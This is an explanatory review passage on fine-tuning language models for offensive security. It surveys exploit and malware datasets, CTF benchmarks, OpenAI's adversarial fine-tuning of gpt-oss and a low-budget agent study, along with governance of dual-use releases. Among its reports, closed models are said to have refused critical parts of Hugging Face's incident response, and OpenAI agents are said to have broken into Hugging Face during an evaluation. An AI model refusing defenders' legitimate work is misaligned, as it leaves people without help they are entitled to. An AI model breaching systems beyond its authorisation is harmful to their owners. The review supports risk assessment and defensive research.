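# Fine-Tuning Language Models for Offensive Security: Published Datasets, Code-Generation Research and Dual-Use Governance

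## Fine-tuning, offensive security and dual use

Offensive security is finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Companies hire authorised testers to do it so they can fix the weaknesses. Criminals and state hackers do it to steal, spy or extort. Both groups use much the same methods, which security researchers have long published as articles, practice exercises and working code.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also learn from that published material. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model to change its skills or behaviour. A collection of exercises once used to teach students can now help fine-tune a model for security work. The resulting model might help a hospital's technicians find a hole in their network before anyone else does, or help somebody break in. Security skills and the data used to teach them are dual-use,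 meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

### From a crash to an exploit

Publications vary widely in how much of an attack they contain. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how language models handle security requests, illustrates the range with a 2016 bug in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

The first part explains the bug, which is that a PHP function handles errors badly, so the program can write data outside the memory meant for it. Defenders can learn from this which component to repair and what to look for in similar code, while attackers learn which code to investigate but get nothing they can run.

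A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a software flaw is real and can be triggered. For the PHP bug, the demonstration crashes the program under a memory-checking tool but gives nobody access to anything. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post on the website of an institute at an Austrian university, argues that such demonstrations help defenders because a maintainer can run one to check whether the bug exists and is still present. This matters more now that language models can produce bug reports in bulk. If a reported bug is imaginary, its demonstration does nothing, and a program can discard the report before anyone reviews it. An attacker learns from the demonstration that the flaw is worth pursuing, but still has to turn a crash into control.

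An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain an unauthorised result. A public exploit for the PHP bug opens a remote shell, which is a command line on another person's server. Authorised testers use exploits to show clients the harm a flaw could cause. A criminal can use the same file on any server whose owner has not installed the fix.

Public repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, and some proofs of concept need little further work to become attacks. Saebo and colleagues therefore had three security experts grade 430 proof-of-concept tasks by how much work an attacker with a correct answer would still have to do. At level 1, the answer shows only that the flaw is reachable, as with the PHP crash. At level 2, the attacker controls some limited effect. At level 3, the attacker has a general, reusable capability, and at level 4, the attacker has the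 unauthorised result itself or something trivially close to it.

Two language models were then asked to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. At level 3, the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 14 to 17 out of 24 tasks and the other's from 11 to 18. At level 4, successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and from 21 to 26. The jump in usefulness to an attacker came between levels 2 and 3. The samples were small, and grading was difficult even for specialists. Any two experts gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether a case was above or below the line between levels 2 and 3 in 82.4% of comparisons. A rule that treated every proof of concept alike would group harmless crashes with near-complete attacks, but experts would still disagree about roughly one case in six under a finer rule.

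### Imitation, reward and automatic checks

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts them further, and there are two main ways to do it.

In imitation training, the trainer supplies requests paired with good answers that someone has already written, and the software changes the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The model learns what the examples contain, including their style and mistakes.

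In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The training software changes the model's weights to make successful behaviour more probable and so raise the average reward over the model's own attempts. Nobody needs to supply a worked solution, and the model may find one that no human wrote down. The trainer does need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds, because a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

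Written solutions suit imitation, but reinforcement learning can use an exercise with an automatic check even if its author never published the answer. Security has many such exercises in the form of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which a player shows success by recovering a hidden string. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained on CTFs at OpenAI to learn how dangerous one of the company's models could become in the hands of attackers. They used public high-school, collegiate and uncategorised competition challenges for training and held back the professional ones for the final test. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning. They also tried imitation briefly for the security tasks and found it minimally effective.

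Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that checking matters because the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. The "law" is a rule of thumb, based on the fact that AI has solved most of the field's benchmarks so far and nearly all of them are easy to check. Wei concedes that a benchmark that was hard to check would have struggled to become popular. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward.

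Exploit writing meets these conditions unusually well. In one of Saebo and colleagues' checks, a program plants a random secret in two copies of a target, one with the flaw and one with the fix. A submission passes only if it recovers the secret from the flawed copy and fails on the fixed one, so a model gets no credit for breaking in through some other hole. No human has to judge the result. They built the check to grade models, but its grade can also serve as a reward in training.

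In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan set AI agents to search for exploits and found the results easy to verify by machine. He argues that moving through a live network is different because a wrong step can alert the defenders and end the attempt for good. Heelan was writing about agents that search for a solution, but training a model to carry out a whole intrusion faces the same obstacle, since an attacker cannot reset somebody else's network and try again repeatedly.

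### Open and closed weights

Who can fine-tune a model, and for what, depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, users send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor for misuse, suspend accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities or permissions that the public version lacks.

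Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) attributes both the benefits and the risks of such models to the same properties: more people can use them, users can adapt them and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither monitor that use nor withdraw the model. Running a model locally lets a company analyse confidential records without sending them to a third party, but it also lets an attacker work entirely offline, where no provider will notice.

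A developer cannot recall released model weights, because every download is a complete copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hosting site can delete its own copy, which hinders casual users. But anyone who already has the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. The developer cannot force an update on those copies, and licence restrictions are hard to enforce against someone whose identity and location are unknown.

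Open weights also weaken refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline requests its developer considers harmful, because anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. But refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading closed models refused to help with critical parts of the company's response, and that its staff used open-weight models instead.

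### Four steps to an attack

A publication could lead to a break-in in four steps. A researcher publishes security material, someone uses it to train a model further, that person shares the result, and an attacker uses the shared model against a real target. The shared model is usually a modified copy of an open-weight model, made by someone other than its developer.

None of these steps guarantees the next. Wallace and colleagues used published challenges to train a specialised model, but OpenAI did not release its weights. They assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A model fine-tuned for ordinary security work may also become better at attacks as a by-product.

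Attackers can also skip steps, for example by running a public exploit without AI, using a model as its developer released it, or training one without releasing it. We can therefore infer little about one step from evidence about another. A higher CTF score shows that training worked, and a download count shows that people wanted the model, but neither shows that anyone used it in an attack. Bengio and colleagues note that even reports of real incidents rarely allow confident attribution to AI, since a rise in attacks may have other causes or reflect better detection.

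### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an exploit or a model is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Estimating it requires comparing what attackers could do with the release and without it, since an attacker who uses the release might have done the same harm anyway. One more exploit for the PHP bug would add almost nothing, because a working one is already public, but a model that could write exploits for bugs nobody has yet exploited might add a good deal.

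Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step assessment. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. They judged six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined incomplete by this standard. They also found that open models added little risk through automated vulnerability detection. That finding is now out of date, because it rested partly on the lack of any known case of attackers succeeding with open models in this way, and models have become far more capable since.

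The weakness of the comparison is that its baseline moves, because each release becomes one of the existing tools against which analysts measure the next. If ten successive releases each raise total risk by 5%, each looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers should set aside the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for a norm or a law, but for a single author whose result is already circulating, the comparison with existing tools still describes what her own decision would change.

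### Three claims that need different evidence

People debating security publications often conflate three claims: that the material is dual-use, that it makes attackers more capable, and that restricting it would reduce harm.

Showing that security work is dual-use is easy but resolves very little, because defensive and offensive tools both rely on automated flaw-finding, and almost anything worth teaching a security professional would also interest a criminal.

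Whether the material makes attackers more capable depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they can understand and apply it. An intelligence agency may learn nothing new from a dataset of exploits, and a beginner may not know how to use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it.

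Showing that a restriction would reduce harm also requires counting what defenders would lose. Openness about software flaws has a good record of helping them. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing details after a fix or a deadline. It makes sense because the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. They had text-generating models in mind, but the warning seems to apply to training data for security models too, because a dataset that improves a model's exploit writing in general does not reveal a specific bug that somebody can patch.

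A restriction also affects different people for different lengths of time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for AI model releases by assuming that each group denied a model finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ per year. The expected capability that immediate release adds for a group t years later is q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute under restriction. With Commey's baseline rates, 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, release adds 39% of the model's full value for attackers at one year and 50% for defenders. Withholding the model would therefore deprive defenders of more capability if it were equally useful to both groups. The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

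Commey does not conclude that developers should release. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, may have almost no other route to the capability. In that case, λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly all of the capability's value. A restriction that barely slows a state agency could still stop many opportunistic attackers.

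## What the published datasets and code-generation studies contain

The form of a security publication largely determines what a model can learn from it. A database entry describes a flaw, a description paired with code shows what to write, an exercise lets a model practice, and a recorded attempt shows each step toward a solution, including the mistakes.

### Archives, question sets and models for defenders

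The oldest collections were not created for AI. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, lists more than 300,000 known flaws and is free to use. Administrators use its entries to see which products a flaw affects and how severe it is, and a model could learn from them to recognise and rank flaws. The exploits themselves are in archives such as Exploit-DB, a public collection of tens of thousands of exploits and proofs of concept that the training company OffSec maintains for testers and researchers.

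OSS-Fuzz is probably better suited to training than either. This Google service continuously tests open-source software by feeding programs many random inputs until something breaks. According to *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark that takes its tasks from the service, OSS-Fuzz has found over 13,000 flaws in more than 1,000 projects since 2016. For each flaw, it produces an input that triggers the fault, reports the flaw to the developers and monitors whether they have fixed it. A researcher can therefore obtain the flawed program, a working proof of concept and the repaired program, which is most of what an automatic check needs.

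Question-and-answer sets mostly cover knowledge. CyberMetric, for example, has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on standards, textbooks and research papers. Such a set can test or teach recall, but choosing the right answer is very different from carrying out security work. CyberLLMInstruct contains pseudo-malicious requests written to test the safeguards of open-weight models.

Cisco and Trend Micro have used security text to build models for defenders. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, released in April 2025, by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of security writing. Cisco published the weights, and its documentation rules out using the model to write malware, phishing messages or attack plans. Trend Micro's Primus, also from 2025, includes training sets as well as models. In its worked examples, a model explains alerts,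 analyses suspicious commands and repairs insecure cloud settings.

Neither release focuses on practice at breaking into systems. This probably limits the models more than Cisco's unenforceable list of forbidden uses does, because a model trained on text about intrusions still has to learn to carry one out.

### From description to code

A group at the University of Naples Federico II, at first with colleagues in North Carolina, has spent years on the narrower question of whether a model can turn a plain-English instruction into attack code. They began with shellcode, the small payload that an exploit runs after taking control of a program. Shellcode is hard to write because it is usually in assembly language, where each line is a single processor instruction.

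*Shellcode_IA32* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2021) pairs 3,200 short pieces of assembly code with English descriptions. About 90% of the code came from real shellcode in Exploit-DB and a similar archive, from 2000 to 2020, and the rest came from books and tutorials. The researchers used the original programmers' comments as descriptions where they could and wrote the others themselves. They published the full dataset on GitHub and said its purpose was to help companies find and patch weaknesses.

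The descriptions average about nine words and the code they describe about four, so to get a whole program, a user has to dictate it almost instruction by instruction. Someone who can do that could nearly write the program unaided, so I expect the dataset to save a competent programmer some time but help a beginner very little.

Their first model reproduced the reference code exactly in 51% of test cases. In *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* (2022), the group used a stronger model and cleaned up its inputs and outputs, and exact matches rose to 90%. They also checked the snippets by hand and judged 93% correct. Of 30 complete programs they tested, the model got 16 entirely right.

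The drop is mostly due to program length, since the test programs averaged 27 lines and one wrong line ruins a program. On average, 96% of a program's lines were correct. If errors were independent, only about a third of 27-line programs would be flawless at that rate. The model did better than that, presumably because its mistakes clustered in a few programs.

The group next studied PowerShell, a scripting language for managing Windows computers that intruders also use once they are inside a network. For *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,127 offensive commands with English descriptions, many of them from public tools that defenders use to rehearse known attacks. They also gathered about 90,000 samples of general PowerShell code without descriptions, and shared both datasets and the trained models. The larger set helped some models early on, but the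 benefit faded as training on the described commands continued. The small set of carefully described commands helped more than the larger set, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to its value for training.

The latest dataset in this line of work contains real malware. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) added 817 malicious scripts to the earlier 1,127 commands, for a total of 1,944 samples. All the scripts were already public, but the researchers removed the obfuscation that malware writers use to evade detection and described each script both in summary and step by step. The published dataset is easier to learn from than the scattered originals.

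Pianese and colleagues chose three open-weight models whose licences did not forbid offensive security work. They also trained a fourth on their own machines, although its licence banned generating malicious code, with no exception for research. They withheld that model's name, its output and the code they had used to train and run it.

### Why similar text does not mean working code

The early scores mostly compare a model's text with a reference program. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words they share. Edit similarity is based on how many single-character changes would turn one into the other, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

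Both can be badly wrong, as two examples in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) show. In the first, a program should check that a number is not zero, but the model writes a check that it is zero. The two versions differ by one character and have an edit similarity of 0.94, but they do opposite things. In the second, two pieces of assembly code correctly copy the same value in different ways, but score only 0.31.

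The researchers also compared 23 automatic measures with human judgement. The typical measure rated the assembly code 7 percentage points too high and the Python code 14 points too low, so no single correction would fix the scores. Checking whether the code compiled helped little, because 72% of the wrong assembly snippets and 79% of the wrong Python snippets compiled without error.

A better test is to check what the code does. *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (2023) describes a method that simulates assembly code with symbols in place of actual values and checks whether it behaves like the reference. For PowerShell, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues ran the generated and reference commands on an isolated Windows machine and compared the resulting events, such as changes to files and network connections. Their score combines precision (the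 share of the generated code's events that the reference also caused) and recall (the share of the reference's events that the generated code reproduced).

The measured benefit of fine-tuning depends on the test. The best of the three fine-tuned models scored only about 22% on BLEU, which measures textual similarity, but all three scored about 88% on behaviour. The free version of ChatGPT at the time, with no special training, scored 7% on BLEU and 83% on behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore roughly tripled the text score but added about five points to the behaviour score anyone could already get from a public chatbot.

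Pianese and colleagues used a similar approach for malware. They ran each generated script and its real counterpart, recorded which detection rules each one triggered, and divided the number of rules triggered by both by the number triggered by at least one. The best model's median score was 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware.

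Those figures combine whole scripts and single commands in roughly equal numbers, and the single commands are presumably easier. The researchers also switched off the test machine's security software, so the results do not show that the malware would get past a working defence. They mention only preliminary tests of the models before training, so it is hard to say how much the dataset helped.

### Exercises a model can attempt

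Benchmarks with runnable environments give a model a computer to work on and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. The CTF benchmarks range roughly from high-school to professional difficulty. InterCode-CTF has 100 challenges from picoCTF, an educational site for high-school students. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) has 200 from a university competition held between 2017 and 2023, and its funders include the US Office of Naval Research and the UK's science department. *Cybench* (2024) has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. It aims to measure the risk of misuse and cites a 2023 US executive order that called for such benchmarks.

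Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* has 1,507 memory-handling errors in C or C++ programs from 188 projects. The model must produce an input that triggers a particular flaw, which gives a proof of concept but not control of a machine. *ExploitGym* (2026) goes further, with 898 tasks that require a model to exploit flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component or the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Testers can switch various defences on or off.

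Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges take a lot of work to keep running. Competition organisers often shut down their servers soon after an event, and a model cannot learn from a written description how a challenge would have responded to different input. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cyber-Zero* that they found faulty challenges in 6% of the CTF benchmarks they used and could not get 17 challenges to run even after repairs.

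### Recorded attempts

Imitation training requires a person or model to solve the exercises and record each step. In August 2025, Terry Yue Zhuo of Monash University and colleagues at Amazon published two methods for producing these records.

Cyber-Zero generates training data by simulating security exercises instead of running them. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 public write-ups in which competitors from 543 competitions explain how they solved a challenge. One language model played the competitor without seeing the write-up. A second model, which had the write-up, simulated the computer's responses and occasionally gave a hint. The researchers kept attempts that recovered the right answer and passed their other checks, and trained models on 9,464 of them.

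Their second project, CTF-Dojo, uses real environments. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 658 challenges from Arizona State University's public teaching archive. Setting one up could take an expert an hour, but the researchers' software prepared each in about half a second, and 98% consistently passed its checks. Models then attempted the challenges, and the researchers selected 486 successful attempts for training. They relied on open-weight models because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training on their models' output.

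The researchers tested both sets on Qwen3, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The results below are converted from percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Further training | High-school tasks (91) | University tasks (192) | Professional tasks (40) | All tasks (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 (22.0%) |
| Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 (33.4%) |
| CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 (31.9%) |

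Training on either dataset raised the number of tasks solved by almost half or more, although the model still failed most of the university and professional tasks. With CTF-Dojo, it solved five fewer tasks than with Cyber-Zero but trained on about a twentieth as many recorded attempts. Real feedback may make each attempt more useful for training, but the gap of five tasks is small and the two projects differed in other ways.

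In the Cyber-Zero tests, training in software engineering was no substitute for training on security tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model with extra software engineering training solved 12.7% of the tasks, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and family. Training it on the Cyber-Zero records raised its score to 26.3%.

The write-ups, which people had posted to teach one another, helped both projects. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues could match write-ups to only 23% of the challenges, but giving models those write-ups as hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217, which provided more successful attempts to train on. The researchers acknowledge that both projects make it easier for attackers as well as defenders to train capable models, and they released the code for both.

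### When a benchmark becomes training data

Zhuo and colleagues counted no training tasks in InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench, Cybench or CyberGym because their developers intended them for testing, but nothing in the files prevents their use for training. A good benchmark already has the restartable environment and automatic check that reinforcement learning needs. For imitation learning, a trainer can run a capable model on the benchmark and keep the successful attempts.

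Features that improve a benchmark for evaluation can also improve it for training. Many *Cybench* tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so *Cybench* divides tasks into subtasks to measure how far a model gets. The same subtasks could be used in training to reward partial progress. *Mastermind* (2026) does something similar with *CyberGym*, using milestones within its tasks as graded feedback for reinforcement learning.

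Withholding *CyberGym* would not necessarily have prevented such training. Its publication saved others some work, but a large company could do that work itself. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on flaws from OSS-Fuzz, which is also *CyberGym*'s source. Xiaomi's researchers chose the task because OSS-Fuzz offers tens of thousands of confirmed examples, more than any other kind of security exercise. They also gave the model a compiled program to run and inspect, as a human analyst would have, whereas *CyberGym* supplies only the source code.

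Training on a benchmark also makes it a less reliable test, because a high score may reflect memorization. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges from CTF-Dojo that overlapped with their tests, and excluded from Cyber-Zero every competition that the tests covered. Testing models on new tasks is another remedy. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) includes a pipeline that builds new environments directly from OSS-Fuzz flaws, though a trainer could use the same pipeline to make more training tasks.

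Some researchers now publish training sets together with the programs that generate them. *Trident* (2026) offers 13,744 records of simulated contests between attacking programs and an AI defender, explicitly for training as well as testing. Anyone can generate more by changing the random starting conditions and rerunning the simulation, so limiting the number of records in a release would restrict very little.

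## How much further training adds to a model's attack capability

Training on published exercises can raise a model's scores considerably, as Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo showed with a mid-sized open-weight model. Both projects were meant to produce good training data, not to test how dangerous a determined person could make a model. Two other groups studied that question in 2025, and their results seem at first to conflict. OpenAI trained one of its own models with some of the best software in the industry and barely improved its hacking. A group led from Princeton University spent less than $36 on computing and reported an improvement of more than 40%.

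Most of the conflict disappears because nearly all of the 40% came from letting the model retry after a failure, and little or none came from further training.

### OpenAI trains its own model to attack

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025, it wanted to know the most harm someone could do with it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this a poor guide because attackers can retrain a model, so they retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, simulating a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They published only an outline of their method.

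The study covered biology and security. For the security half, the researchers trained the model on 264 public CTFs in cryptography, web applications, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). They used reinforcement learning and gave the model a command line with ordinary security tools installed. They used Cybench, minus a few overlapping challenges, to decide when to stop training, and the held-back professional challenges for the final test.

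The model could also browse the web, where people post solutions to old challenges. Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find that held a solution, along with any page containing a challenge's answer, and saw no cheating. The model could still use any solutions it had memorised, but these would have raised its scores both before and after the extra training, so they should not distort the comparison much.

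CTFs are short, so the researchers added five cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where an attack takes several steps. In the hardest, an online shop, the model had to move between several machines by combining a server with no login, a database flaw and leaked passwords.

Training seemed to help slightly on the professional CTFs, but the trained model's scores stayed within the original's margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, a closed OpenAI model already available to the public. In the model card released with gpt-oss, OpenAI (2025) reported that the trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges.

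On the ranges, every model scored 0% without help, before and after training. OpenAI's two documents differ on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", but the model card reports that no model solved any range even with hints. This may be because the study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card gives results for the released one.

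OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the trained model did not reach "High", the company's label for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### Why the extra training did so little

In the biology half of the study, the model improved substantially, mostly because training stopped it from refusing and taught it to search the web better. Neither change helped with security. gpt-oss did not refuse any of the security tests even before training. After training, the model still did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

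Most of the model's mistakes were general rather than specific to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread its tools' output, gave up too early on ideas that were working and sometimes guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length to carry out tasks on a computer, and further training on a few hundred hacking exercises did not correct the mistakes that remained.

Wallace and colleagues also tried alternatives to reinforcement learning. For imitation training, they collected successful attempts by an internal forerunner of o3 and trained gpt-oss to copy them. They also had gpt-oss reword the examples, in case the other model's style was hindering training, but neither version helped. They then tried better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. At each step, the model proposed several actions and chose the best one. None of these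 methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

These are fairly convincing reasons for a small effect, but the experiment could also have missed a larger one. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported a measure called pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts drawn from those 16 succeeded. For a challenge that the model solves c times in n attempts, the general formula is

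pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A challenge that the model solves once in 16 attempts scores 75%, and one it solves twice scores 95%. Suppose training made the model so reliable that it solved the second challenge 15 times out of 16. The score could rise by only five points. Pass@12 suits an attacker who can try as often as they like, but it would hide most of the benefit to an attacker who gets one chance.

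The ranges had the opposite problem. When every model scores zero on a test, the scores show that none can pass it, but not whether training brought one of them closer.

Another limitation was the training data, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge was small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about). They did not test whether gpt-oss would have learned more from a large collection of real flaws, such as OSS-Fuzz's.

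### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. This makes gross carelessness unlikely, though the review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

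METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for what counts as "High". OpenAI told METR that it decides by weighing test results, threats and safeguards together. Outsiders can therefore see that the trained gpt-oss scored below o3, and that OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" threshold, but they can't tell where that threshold is.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had separately examined o3 and a smaller OpenAI model. It found that neither could solve hard challenges, and that in some runs a model found information essential to getting further access and then ignored it. Irregular concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as an attack tool, which gives some independent support for treating o3 as a low bar in 2025.

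In the security tests, however, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models from other companies, which is the comparison needed to estimate marginal risk. An attacker who could already use o3 would have gained little skill from gpt-oss, but o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could monitor its use. The security results do not show how much gpt-oss added to the attack capability of the open-weight models already in circulation.

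METR also points to a gap in the threat model, because OpenAI did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the weights for others to build on. A security company could do the same with good intentions, and a less capable attacker could then start from the company's model.

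### What $36 of computing bought

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, the Princeton-led group (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with few resources: eight hours on a single H100, a processor commonly used for AI. The attacker had the model itself and a way to tell whether an attempt had worked, but no stronger model to learn from and no outside knowledge. The group set a fixed computing limit partly because policymakers had considered one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model up to a set amount of further computing.

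The researchers built their agent from Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, and existing CTF scaffolding that lets the model run commands and respond to the results. Their main test was InterCode-CTF, the set based on high-school challenges. They removed ten faulty tasks, used 54 for development and kept 36 for testing.

The attacker could improve the agent in five ways:

- give it more rounds of commands in each attempt
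- let it attempt the task again from the beginning
- have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- have the model redesign the agent's workflow before the attack
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts, which the researchers call self-training

Only self-training changes the model's weights. The other four leave the model exactly as its developer released it.

The table gives the average number of test tasks solved, calculated from the researchers' counts of failures. The starting figures differ slightly, presumably because they are averages over different sets of runs.

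| Change to the agent | Solved before (of 36) | Solved after (of 36) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | 19.8 | 20.9 | +3 |
| Ten attempts instead of one | 20.9 | 29.0 | +22 |
| Ten attempts, rewriting the instructions after each failure | 19.8 | 29.3 | +26 |
| Workflow redesigned twice | 19.8 | 22.8 | +8 |
| Self-training, five passes through the data | 19.8 | 19.2 | −2 |

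Wei and colleagues measured the headline 40% gain, shown in the third row, from a starting score of 58%, or about 21 of 36 high-school challenges. The score rose to about 81%, an absolute gain of about 23 percentage points, or eight challenges. But ten attempts without rewriting the instructions reached almost the same score. Rewriting them made the search a little more efficient, and by the tenth attempt the advantage was about a third of a challenge.

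The evidence on self-training is mixed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful attempts from one run on the development tasks. They write that the model trained for five passes consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but in their own breakdown of failures, it failed 16.8 tasks on average and the original failed 16.2. A difference that small is probably noise. The experiment gives little reason to credit fine-tuning with any noticeable part of the 40%.

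Training a model only on its own successes mostly reinforces what it can already do. The model may become more consistent, but its attempts also become less varied. After ten passes through the data, the model did better than the less-trained version on the development tasks when given one attempt, but worse when given many. It also got stuck repeating itself twice as often on the test tasks.

Self-training was also an inefficient use of this budget. Collecting the examples, training on them and testing the result took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left time for at most three further attempts. Without training, the full eight hours would have allowed 33. The untrained model solved 72% of the tasks within three attempts and 81% within ten, so training would have had to raise the three-attempt rate by about nine points to match ten attempts by the untrained model. Training might make more sense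 for an attacker with many targets, who would train once but have to repeat the retries for each target.

### A relative gain depends on its starting point

On harder tests, the same 40% improvement would mean solving only a few more tasks. With 20 rounds per attempt, the agent solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench, so a 40% improvement would add one more. On the university-level NYU challenges, it solved 6.5 out of 200, and a 40% improvement would raise its score from about 3% to about 5%.

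Wei and colleagues did not measure a 40% gain on either of the harder sets. They tried longer attempts and more attempts on both, but tested self-training, rewritten instructions and redesigned workflows only on the high-school tasks. Going from 20 to 30 rounds made almost no difference to single attempts on the harder sets. So the claim that a small budget can raise attack capability by 40% holds for tasks the model could already solve more than half the time.

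Percentage points can also mislead, because a rise from 1% to 5% looks smaller than one from 58% to 63% even if it matters more. Reporting the number of tasks solved before and after training avoids both problems.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two groups used different baselines. The Princeton-led group of Wei and colleagues started from one attempt, so its gain includes the improvement from retrying. If it had started from ten attempts, its best method would have added less than one percentage point. That is about as small as the gain OpenAI found, where the scores before extra training already allowed 12 attempts.

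The models also differed in how much room they had to improve. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder was a smaller, older model that often failed for basic reasons. On the university challenges, about a fifth of its failures ended with output too badly formatted for the agent software to read, and another sixth ended with the model repeating the same response. Retrying can get past these errors without teaching the model anything about security.

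The final tests also differed in difficulty. Many of the high-school challenges were just beyond the Princeton agent's reach, so a second or third attempt could succeed. The professional challenges and ranges gave gpt-oss fewer easy gains. A million-dollar budget, about 28,000 times the Princeton one, did not make up for the harder problems, and the attacker was also trying to improve a better model.

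Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo fit the same explanation. Both used far more successful attempts as training data than the Princeton-led group had, and both started with a base model that had a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI also used examples from a stronger model, but gpt-oss was perhaps too close to that model's level to learn much from them. These few experiments suggest that security data helps most when it teaches a model something it lacks, and that the better models of 2025 had already learned most of what public CTFs could teach them.

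### From exercises to real attacks

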